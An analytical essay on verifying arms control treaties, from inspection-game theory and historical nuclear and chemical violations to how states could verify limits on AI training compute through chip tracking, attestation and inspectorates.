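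A state that cheats will avoid places where it expects an inspection. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between state and inspector, and *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reviews their use for arms treaties. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives a simple example. A state gains 2 if it cheats and is not inspected, loses 1 if it cheats and is inspected, and gets 0 if it complies. It therefore has a reason to cheat if the chance of inspection is below two-thirds.

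Their inspector also wastes effort by visiting an honest state. With the payoffs they use, the inspector ends up visiting two-thirds of the time and the state ends up cheating a quarter of the time. If the state never cheated, the inspector would stop visiting, and the state would then gain by cheating again. A treaty can prevent this by committing inspectors in advance to visit more than two-thirds of the time, whether or not they expect to find anything.

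Kolokoltsov and Yang found very few models with more than one inspected party. One is in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, where Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), with the IAEA in mind, asked how an inspectorate should divide a fixed amount of effort between two states. The answer depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort. If five inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a violation and ten have an 80% chance, the inspectorate should send five to each state, because sending all ten to one state picked at random would give only a 40% chance of catching a violation in either state. But some tasks need a large team. If five inspectors have a 20% chance and ten have an 80% chance, the inspectorate should send all ten to a random state, which gives each state a 40% chance of being caught, compared with 20% if the team is split.

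Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that rules that fix in advance how inspection effort is divided can waste a lot of it. This is an argument against the caps and formulas in large treaties, though governments had reasons for wanting them. Choosing at random which of two states receives all ten inspectors is fair beforehand, but the chosen state may still feel unfairly treated.

*An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends this work to several countries with several facilities each. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) takes deterrence as the goal when dividing effort among many states. Kolokoltsov and Yang drop the usual assumption that inspected parties don't affect one another. Their inspector spends more when the average level of cheating rises and spreads the effort evenly, so each party's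 risk depends on what the others do. In a very large group, one party's cheating barely changes the average and so barely raises its own risk. Spreading effort this way therefore does little to deter a single determined cheat, which is another argument for treating states differently.

The IAEA's practice has changed more slowly than its theory. Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, found that the agency's effort in 2013 and 2014 still closely followed the size of each state's nuclear industry, although it was already moving to plans for whole states. This surprised him, because a state with twice as many plants doesn't necessarily have twice as many ways to get material for a bomb.

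### False alarms

Inspectors can suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. If each innocent state has a 1% chance a year of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm a year among n innocent states is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| States | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Average number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.3 |
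| 190 | 85% | 1.9 |

Two parties could go for decades without a false alarm, while an inspectorate with 190 member states should expect one or two a year. To bring its yearly chance of a false alarm down to the two-party level, the inspectorate would have to cut the rate for each state to about one in 9,400. With the same instruments, it would have to ignore weaker signs of cheating and would miss more real violations.

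An alarm's credibility depends on how likely the accused state was to cheat in the first place, not on how many states have joined the treaty. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of violations and wrongly accuse 1% of compliant states. If one state in 190 is cheating, about a quarter of alarms will be genuine. If two rivals each have a one-in-ten chance of cheating, 87% will be. Large treaties include many states with no wish to cheat, so their alarms deserve more scepticism on average, but an alarm about a state with a strong motive can be as credible as one between rivals.

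A second, closer look greatly reduces false accusations. If it clears 95% of innocent states and confirms 90% of real violators, the yearly chance of wrongly accusing any of the 190 falls from 85% to about 9%. The share of accusations that are genuine rises from a quarter to 85%, while the chance of catching a real violator falls only from 60% to 54%. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a system that uses a second look to check satellites for nuclear warheads. Its first test would wrongly flag one satellite in a thousand, or at most about ten in all, and another spacecraft would examine those from closer range. On the ground, a second look usually requires the host's consent or a treaty right to enter.

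### When one weapon is enough

Inspectors also need to know how large a violation they are looking for. Between two rivals with large arsenals, the worry is that cheating will shift the balance. Fifty hidden Russian warheads would hardly have done that under New START, because they would have been about 3% of the treaty's limit. Among states that have promised to have no nuclear weapons, inspectors need to look for a violation as small as one state's first weapon.

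In the sampling example, if a serious violation needs only one site instead of five, the chance that inspectors visit a site involved in it falls from 77% to 25% with two parties and from 12% to 2.5% with twenty. But how small a serious violation can be depends mostly on the subject of the treaty. Argentina and Brazil are only two states, and a first bomb would matter as much between them as in a treaty with 190 members.

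A larger membership brings more disagreement about which violations are serious. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) recount in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the United States considered a Soviet radar a plain violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, while its allies doubted the radar's importance. They think that if those allies had been parties to the treaty, the allies would almost certainly not have kept demanding the radar's removal for six years, as the United States did.

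### How violations came to light

The radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, is one of the best-known violations of a two-party treaty. The table also lists Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which the United States said broke the INF Treaty, and five cases from treaties with more parties.

| Case | Who found it, and how | How late | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The United States, by satellite, in 1983 | A few years into construction, before the radar worked | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
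| 9M729 missile | The United States, through intelligence; public accusation in 2014 | About six years after the first flight tests, by the American account | Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | IAEA inspectors after the 1991 war, helped by defectors and foreign intelligence | About a decade | Inspectors dismantled the programme; sanctions continued until the 2003 war |
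| North Korea's plutonium | The IAEA, from samples, in 1992 | Within months of the first declaration | North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran's enrichment programme | An exile group named a secret site in 2002; the IAEA confirmed it in 2003 | About 18 years after the work began | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli and American intelligence, by 2007 | About six years into construction, by the American account | Israel bombed it; the IAEA's Board found a breach in 2011 |
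| Syria's chemical weapons | OPCW staff, from gaps in the declaration and from victims and samples | Doubts within a year or so; the full extent was still unclear after more than a decade | Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 and recovered them under a new government |

Satellites were well suited to detecting the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a huge building far inland. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Koch and colleagues say that when the parties signed the treaty, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to notice. The Soviet Union built one anyway because it expected an American reaction it could tolerate.

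The 9M729 was much harder to find. The last INF inspection had taken place thirteen years before Washington made its accusation public. Smith notes that when senators debated New START in 2010, they didn't know that Russia was already preparing to break the INF Treaty. But he doesn't blame the end of monitoring at Votkinsk, because the monitors were never supposed to find secret missiles.

North Korea provides the best evidence in favour of an inspectorate. It had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA laboratories found signs in samples from the plant that it had done so more than once. American satellite pictures then pointed to two suspected waste sites that could have settled the matter. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.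 The agency had detected the problem early and had good evidence, but a 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years without ending the programme.

In Iraq and Iran, inspectors were checking declared plants while the important work went on elsewhere. They learned of Iraq's work as a result of a war and of Iran's from exiles. Once told where to look, they were good at establishing what had happened. The two governments that knew about Syria's reactor did not tell the IAEA before Israel destroyed it. Inspectors reached the site nine months later, after Syria had cleared the ruins.

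OPCW inspectors had much better access in Syria, yet they also missed a great deal. According to SIPRI, the chemical programme that Syria declared in 2013 seemed to have gone by 2016, but investigators later established that the government had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In 2020 the OPCW's staff formally accused Syria of breaking the ban on use, the first such charge against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria had declared only 26 sites, and more than 100 others are now under suspicion. After its government fell in December 2024, OPCW teams made eight trips to 23 sites by the end of 2025 and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least two locations, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The British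 Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 munitions were destroyed in August 2026.

National intelligence supplied the first evidence in both two-party cases and for Syria's reactor. The same American agencies that watched Krasnoyarsk also watched Iraq, North Korea and Syria, so it would be odd to credit their ability to detect cheating to the two-party treaties alone.

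### Why these are not success rates

Koch and colleagues conclude that governments can generally enforce compliance more easily in two-party agreements. Of their four cases, which also include Germany after the First World War, only Krasnoyarsk ended in success. It was also the only purely two-party case, but one success is weak evidence for a general rule. They acknowledge that Moscow might have held out longer without Gorbachev, and they note that the 1994 deal with North Korea was also between two governments. The 9M729 dispute, still unresolved when they wrote, ended with the violation uncorrected and the treaty no longer in force.

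Koch and colleagues give a good explanation of why numbers might matter, which is that enforcers can disagree and a violator can exploit this. Britain and France were the only two powers that mattered in enforcing Germany's disarmament in the 1920s, and they were allies, yet they disagreed often enough for Germany to take advantage. On Iraq, only two of the five permanent members of the Security Council stayed firm. But Koch and colleagues also suggest that the most important factor may be how much each side cares. Saddam Hussein and North Korea's leaders believed their regimes were at stake, while many of the governments facing them wanted to get back to normal business, and a single opponent can lose interest in the same way.

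Violation rates are a misleading way to compare treaties whose members have different motives to cheat. The ABM and INF treaties lasted 30 and 31 years with two main parties each, or about 120 years of membership in all. Their two violations amount to one for every 60 years of membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had perhaps 150 members without nuclear weapons, on average, for 50 years, so the four nuclear violations in the table amount to one for about every 1,900 years of membership. That rate is about one-thirtieth of the rate for the two smaller treaties, but most of the larger treaty's members never wanted a bomb, whereas the two superpowers had strong reasons to seek an advantage over each other.

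No one can count the violations that stayed hidden, so a treaty with good verification may have a worse record than one with poor verification because it catches more cheating. Russia appears to have complied with New START, but Smith points out that the United States would not have found any violation that Russia hid successfully. Nor can anyone count the times a government decided not to cheat because it feared exposure, and Koch and colleagues concede that their sample can tell them little about this because it consists entirely of violations. The cases are more useful for learning where the process failed, which in this group was in the response at least as often as in detection.

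### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can take place anywhere in a member state and last 84 hours, with no limit on the number of inspectors. No member has requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such an inspection "uncharted territory" two years after the attack on Douma.

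The obstacle to a challenge inspection is getting a government to request one, not the voting rule. Under that "red light" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without ever requesting an inspection there. He expected any government considering a request to weigh the politics of the accusation, the need to protect its intelligence sources and the risk that the other side would demand an inspection in return.

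The likely result is also discouraging. Tucker thought inspectors would probably not find anything as clear as filled munitions, although they might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. Even that can be hard to interpret. In British trial inspections, inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who were too helpful. The accuser would have used up political capital and perhaps exposed a source, and the Council would still have to decide what the evidence meant. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it.

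In a large treaty, each government can also hope that another will accuse a cheat first, since all would share the benefit of exposing it but the accuser would bear most of the burden. Members also use less confrontational methods. They can ask each other for clarification, and the OPCW's head can send a fact-finding mission after serious allegations of chemical weapons use (International Peace Institute, 2017). That power helped with Syria, but it does not cover a secret stockpile that nobody has used. Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. Yet the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026) asks the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and does not ask for a challenge inspection in Russia.

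The right to request a challenge inspection might deter cheating even if it is never used, since a government can't be sure its rivals won't invoke it. The OPCW's members have asked its staff since 2003 to stay ready for such an inspection, a request that the OPCW (2025) still cites. But Tucker reported fears in 2002 that the right would lose all credibility if nobody exercised it, and the Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent.

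Automatic triggers could remove part of the problem. The treaty would list events in advance, such as a declaration a year overdue or an unexplained gap in a plant's records. Any of these would lead to an inspection without a government having to ask for it. Since no government would have made an accusation, the inspected state would have nobody to retaliate against. If 1% of the OPCW's 193 members tripped a trigger by mistake each year, there would be about two unnecessary inspections, which seems bearable, but at 5% there would be about ten. Tucker's workshop imagined a team of 30 for one large site, offset by cutting routine inspections.

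Triggers would work best for declared sites, which can be measured. No one files records for an undeclared plant, so finding it would still depend on tips from governments. A cheating party that knows the thresholds can also try to stay below them. The parties could cover some of this gap with a few short-notice inspections each year at places chosen by lot, anywhere in any member state, though the sampling example suggests that these would rarely find anything by themselves.

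A trigger for inspections also doesn't make the response to a violation any more certain. Roberts, in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, wants the Security Council to respond to nuclear violations more firmly and predictably. Governments could in principle agree on some penalties in advance, and might accept the automatic loss of a vote or of access to sensitive technology. The permanent members of the Security Council seem much less likely to give up their vetoes over sanctions on a friend. The cases of North Korea and Syria suggest that states with powerful friends have the least to fear from being caught cheating.

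## Verifying compute limits as more states join

A treaty on AI could begin with one rule requiring states to declare any training run above a set amount of computation, the training threshold, and let others monitor it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this rule as a test case for a deal between the United States and China. Both countries could keep building more powerful models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

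The number of states that the rule has to cover depends on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Where the proposals give numbers, licensing or monitoring begins between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations, and bans begin between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. The table converts some of these thresholds into numbers of chips, on the assumption that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does 400 trillion useful operations a second in training and accounts for about one kilowatt of a data centre's power.

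| Threshold (operations) | H100 chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW |

A run of 10²⁷ operations needs a huge industrial site or several large ones, while a big university could own 320 chips. A developer willing to wait a year could reach any of these thresholds with about a quarter as many chips.

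### The United States and China alone

Each side would start by looking for the other's data centres from above. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that distinguishes it from an ordinary warehouse. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, has used public records and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state trying to hide a site might conceal even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

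Next, each side would declare its chips and where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than buildings, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several data centres. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If the owner of a site declared 50,000 chips but had moved 500 of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for about 300 chosen at random from the declared list would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would also install cameras to show whether any chips left the site. The gate monitors at Votkinsk and Magna did similar work for missiles. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up such inspections within a year.

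Inspectors also have to check what the chips are doing, which a chip count doesn't show. The operator would keep a record of every large job and give the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The string reveals nothing by itself, but it would let inspectors detect any later change to the record. Inspectors would pick parts of the record at random and have a separate data centre repeat those calculations. If the results matched, the job had probably run as declared. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the parties build and guard this data centre together in a neutral place, so that neither could see the other's code and only the result of the check would leave the building.

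The records also have to account for nearly all the chips' time, much as a plutonium plant has to account for its material. A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 69 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for a little over a third of the time, the remaining chip-hours are too few for a secret run of that size. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, they would have to confirm about 94%. Inspectors would need good measurements to do this, because some of the evidence may be indirect, such as how much power the chips drew.

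Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check that requires no access to code. The operator would wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The operator could still use the chips to answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring by eye and leave cameras to monitor it. However, slow connections would also hamper legitimate work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication might get around the limit.

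Finally, the chips could supply attestations. A chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages that anyone can check but only that chip could have produced. To show roughly where it is, a chip would reply to servers in known places, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. It could also sign a record of the work it had done. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip, so the method depends on keeping the key secret from the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip.

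### What exists and what is still research

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible methods into six layers. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's failures.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Limited versions on sale; probably not secure against a determined state |
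| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Physical sensors | Separate devices measure power use and other signs, for comparison with declared work | Suitable sensors may exist; parts of the analysis are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
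| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Already in use; hard for outsiders to check |

The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people on Gemini. But a state could limit a forbidden project to a small, closely watched team, and projects may need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

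The technical layers need more time. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government, and expected better ones to take at least two years to develop. Replacing old chips would also be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times as many AI chips. Devices that sit beside the chips would avoid most of that cost. Harack and colleagues think some might need only several months of concentrated work, while Scher and Thiergart estimated one to three years for a secure processor in a tamper-proof box. The shorter estimate seems optimistic, because two rival governments would each have to take the equipment apart and approve it.

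In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on exported chips that could work in about a year. These checks are designed for a government enforcing its own export rules, which is easier than satisfying a rival. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For now, a US-China agreement would have to rely on satellites, spies, visits and cameras. These methods are good for counting chips at known sites but much worse at showing what those chips did.

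### Chips outside both countries

The United States and China could carry out all of these checks perfectly and still miss a large run in a third country. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million, about 6% of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If these chips performed like H100s, 1% of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

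These figures also count chips by owner, and an owner's chips may be in another country. An American company may keep some of its chips in Ireland or Malaysia, where American inspectors have no more right of entry than Chinese ones. A Chinese company might own few chips abroad but rent many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that an agreement would need commitments from every state that hosts large-scale computing, because such a state could break the rules itself or rent its chips to a party that wanted to.

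A US-China deal could use side agreements like those that let Soviet inspectors into American missile bases in Western Europe. Those agreements worked for the INF Treaty because the United States knew which foreign bases held its missiles. But neither the US nor the Chinese government has a complete list of the places where its companies rent computing power.

### Adding the states that make chips

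The first states to add would be the very few that make the chips and the machines for producing them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the fast memory that goes beside the processor: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories produce cutting-edge AI chips.

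Adding Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore bring in only a few sites. South Korea has no need to inspect the Netherlands. If the United States and China inspected each other and all three newcomers, there would be eight inspecting relationships, as many as START I had after the Soviet Union broke up. The two countries could then follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

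The new secrets are a bigger obstacle than the new sites. TSMC's production methods are among the most valuable in any industry, and China would like to have them, so Taiwan would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials walk through its factories. But inspectors could stay outside if they only needed to count finished chips and record serial numbers at the gate. A neutral body could do that and pass on only the totals and destinations. Chip-making is therefore one area where an inspectorate could be worth having even in a two-party deal.

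Taiwan also raises a legal problem, since China claims it as its own territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. The IAEA set a partial precedent by applying safeguards in Taiwan, which is not a member. A compute treaty might copy that arrangement, but China would have to accept it for an industry that matters far more to its rivalry with the United States than Taiwan's nuclear industry does.

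Tracking only new chips would miss the more than 20 million that already exist, and nobody has recorded where all of those are. This gap would shrink as older chips wore out or became obsolete, but even if every factory began tracking tomorrow, tracked chips would take well over a year to make up most of the world's computing power. The producing countries also have less to gain than the two main parties do. The Netherlands, for example, would accept inspections so that the United States and China could monitor each other, and it might reasonably ask for access to the results.

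### Adding hosts and cloud companies

The next group of states, those that host large data centres or whose companies rent out computing power, adds many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Many of these contain few AI chips, but the estimate probably missed some Chinese sites and private company facilities, and it predates much of the recent construction. An inspectorate could still manage this number, since the IAEA already covers more than 1,400 places.

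As more states join, inspections also put a wider variety of secrets at risk. A cloud data centre holds the work of thousands of customers, who may include hospitals, banks and foreign governments. Inspections of American missile bases put American secrets at risk, but inspectors who examined the job records of a cloud company in Ireland might learn something about a German carmaker or the French health service, neither of which had agreed to the inspection. The host government would need rules to protect these customers, and the customers' own governments would probably want a say in them.

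A developer that rents compute can divide a run as well as hide it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer buys a fifth of that from each of five companies in five countries. Each company would see a job well under the threshold. If the five governments shared their records only with selected partners, perhaps none of them would see the total. A clearing house that received records from all five could add them up if it could tell that the customers were connected. A rule about totals across many cloud companies therefore probably needs a central body to collect reports, which a treaty with two parties can do without.

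It may also be unclear who broke the rule. The customer may have lied to the cloud company, the company may have ignored the violation, or the host government may have known about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making companies and governments report suspicious use, so that failing to report would itself count against them. That would help in clear cases, but a government with honest intentions and a weak regulator would look much the same as one that was helping someone cheat.

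American export controls already apply in many of these countries, but they provide little verification. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Avellar and Grunewald point out that the controls work only if someone can confirm who uses a chip and for what, notice when a middleman sends it to a forbidden destination, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The rules provide no way to do any of this. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking each chip's location, user and use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has too few staff to do this alone, so they would have it share the work with exporters and accredited private auditors.

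Such checks could begin without a treaty, because a seller can make them a condition of sale. But they would leave China relying on American companies for its evidence about chips in third countries. American sales conditions also don't apply to the AI chips that China makes. A treaty would have to give both sides access to the same reports, or have somebody else collect them.

### Adding everyone

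Most states have few advanced chips, so admitting them would add little verification work at first. They resemble states with almost no nuclear material, which the IAEA for years excused from most of its procedures. States with few chips would contribute mainly by promising not to host undeclared data centres. If 40 states stayed outside the treaty, a company could try to put an undeclared data centre in any of them, although it would still have to get chips past the tracking system.

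If a treaty lowers its compute threshold to keep up with better training methods, fewer chips will be needed to reach it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. A model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a treaty meant to cover any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need a threshold of about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. Over those four years, the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold in 90 days would drop from 32,000 to 320.

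The methods for finding hidden sites stop working at 320 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with cooling equipment like that of an ordinary shop or office. The 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres large enough to power that many chips at 10,000 to 30,000, at least seven times the number of places the IAEA covers. Almost any state could host one. So even if no government changed its mind, a treaty that needed perhaps a dozen members when it began might need nearly all states a few years later.

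The parties could leave the threshold unchanged if they cared only about the most advanced models. More computation still makes models more capable, so the leading developers would probably remain above it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes roughly this view. It questions whether states can hold back a particular ability indefinitely, and describes verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while others prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap to develop. The treaty could then stay fairly small, but it would no longer cover everything it covered when it was signed.

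Revising the threshold would get harder with more members. Two governments can change a threshold in a joint commission, while the IAEA's stricter rules for states with little nuclear material took effect one state at a time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI changes every six to 24 months, while the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons remain largely suitable. A compute treaty with many members would need a body that could change the threshold by vote, and some states would hesitate to join on those terms.

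### Checking chips instead of pairs of states

Attestation could remove much of the extra work that comes with more members. When states inspect each other, the work can grow with the number of pairs of states. A signed report from a chip takes the same work to produce however many governments read it. If 20 million chips each reported their location once a day, every party could run the same software on the same reports, whether the treaty had two parties or fifty.

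A shared register would help even without attestation. Suppose someone has diverted 3,200 of the 20.2 million chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in three months. Inspectors who tried to locate about 19,000 chips, chosen at random from the whole register, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample size would be the same whether the chips were in two states or fifty. But if every party insisted on drawing its own sample, two parties would make 38,000 checks and fifty would make 950,000.

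The weakness is that a missing chip would not necessarily have been diverted. In a sample of that size, inspectors should expect to find about three chips missing because they had been diverted. If one entry in a thousand was wrong for innocent reasons, such as a broken chip that nobody had struck off the list, they would also find about 19 false alarms. They would have to follow up all 22, and the diverted chips would be easy to explain away as clerical errors.

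Attestation also replaces one kind of trust with another, because every party has to believe that the chip's design contains no hidden way to cheat, that the factory followed the design, and that nobody has copied the keys. Chinese officials would have to believe this about chips from American companies, and American officials about chips from Huawei. Harack and colleagues say there is no practical way to examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The company that sells a chip usually also decides which basic software it will accept, and a government can pressure that company.

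Getting every party to accept a verification design becomes harder as more parties join. If each party had a 95% chance of accepting a design, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 90% with two parties and about 36% with twenty. Governments don't decide independently, since allies tend to follow each other's experts, so the true figure for twenty would be higher. But a single objection from China or the United States could defeat a design, however many others had approved it.

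A failure in chip-based reporting would also spread further than a failure in human inspection. A corrupt inspector spoils the evidence from the places she visits, but if somebody stole a key that a manufacturer used to vouch for millions of chips, every report from those chips would be in doubt at once, in every member state.

Separate verification devices are easier to trust than AI chips, because they can be much simpler and made in older factories. The parties could design them together, watch them being made, and each take apart a random sample. Harack and colleagues suggest using two systems at once with different sources of trust, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the other. A neutral data centre is harder to share. Fifty governments would have more trouble than two agreeing on a site, because each would have to believe that none of the others could break into it.

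Some designs go further, letting a chip run only while it has a valid licence. In a treaty between two rivals, each could insist that no licence be withdrawn without its consent. A large organisation that decided withdrawals by vote could switch off one member's data centres over its objections. This power would make violations much harder, but a government that relied on those chips for its hospitals or its army would have good reason to refuse them.

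### A three-layer inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, of the Alva Myrdal Centre, propose a new organisation for an AI treaty with many members. They would model it on the OPCW, particularly in its dealings with companies, and borrow the idea of a shared monitoring network from the CTBTO. The network, as the first of three layers, would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements companies volunteered. The second layer would be site visits, either routine ones to the largest sites or visits prompted by an anomaly or a member's request. The third would be challenge inspections triggered automatically by anomalies in the data.

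The seismic stations are only a loose model for the first layer. An explosion shakes the ground whether or not a government wants it to, and the CTBTO's stations record the movement directly. Figures on electricity and cloud use, by contrast, come from utilities and companies that answer to the government being checked. That government could have the figures altered before they are sent, so the organisation would need its own meters or some other way to confirm them.

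Nobody has tested the automatic triggers either, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues list setting their sensitivity among the work still to do. Electricity use alone would be a poor trigger, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital. If each compliant data centre had a 1% chance a month of setting off an inspection, 1,325 sites would produce about 160 needless visits a year, fewer than the OPCW makes to chemical plants. If the threshold fell and the treaty covered 30,000 sites, there would be 3,600 needless visits a year, more than all the visits the IAEA makes. The organisation would then have to make the triggers less sensitive, even though the lower threshold would require it to detect smaller runs.

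Hiring inspectors could be as hard as finding the sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, so it loses people just as they become experienced. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's, with 275 inspectors, would pay up to $36 million a year at current inspector salaries and about $138 million at $500,000 each, not far below the IAEA's budget for safeguards.

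The organisation wouldn't need 275 such engineers. Most visits would involve counting chips and checking cameras and wiring, which a trained technician can do. The experts would mainly have to judge whether a job record was plausible and whether somebody had tampered with the equipment, and a few dozen might be enough. The organisation could borrow them from companies or governments, but UNSCOM showed the risks of relying on experts who work for someone else. An engineer on loan from one AI company would also be examining its competitors' records.

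The shortage of experts is a reason to pool them. If twenty states inspected each other, each would need its own team, and most could not hire one. A central body would need to recruit only one team. The United States and China would need such a body least, since both already have AI specialists in or close to government.

### Better monitoring and more secrets

All these methods might improve without bringing an agreement closer. Daley argues that the problems of verification make one another worse in AI. Suppose a data centre reports only the times when its chips are busy or idle. A rival could use AI to combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, and work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. It could also store the reports and analyse them again later with better tools.

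The inspected state would respond by supplying less information. The other side would then be less certain about compliance, and its domestic opponents of the agreement would use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would revive the fear of spying. A monitoring tool that catches more violations can therefore narrow the range of terms both sides would accept. Coe and Vaynman's model has the same tension between too little transparency and too much. Daley adds that the limits on acceptable transparency shift as analysis improves, and that each side's reaction can push them further apart.

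His remedy is to design the system so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, a property he calls filterability. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test the methods together before governments take fixed positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took them two decades.

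Nothing in the argument shows that the cycle has to get worse each time. The American and Russian militaries learned over the years to admit inspectors without giving too much away. AI companies and governments could learn this too, if the technology developed slowly enough. Daley's case also involves only two parties, apart from a small joint secretariat. With more members, more governments would receive the data and more parliaments would have to be satisfied that the checks were strict enough. Sending the raw data only to a secretariat would limit how widely it was shared but do little to satisfy the parliaments.

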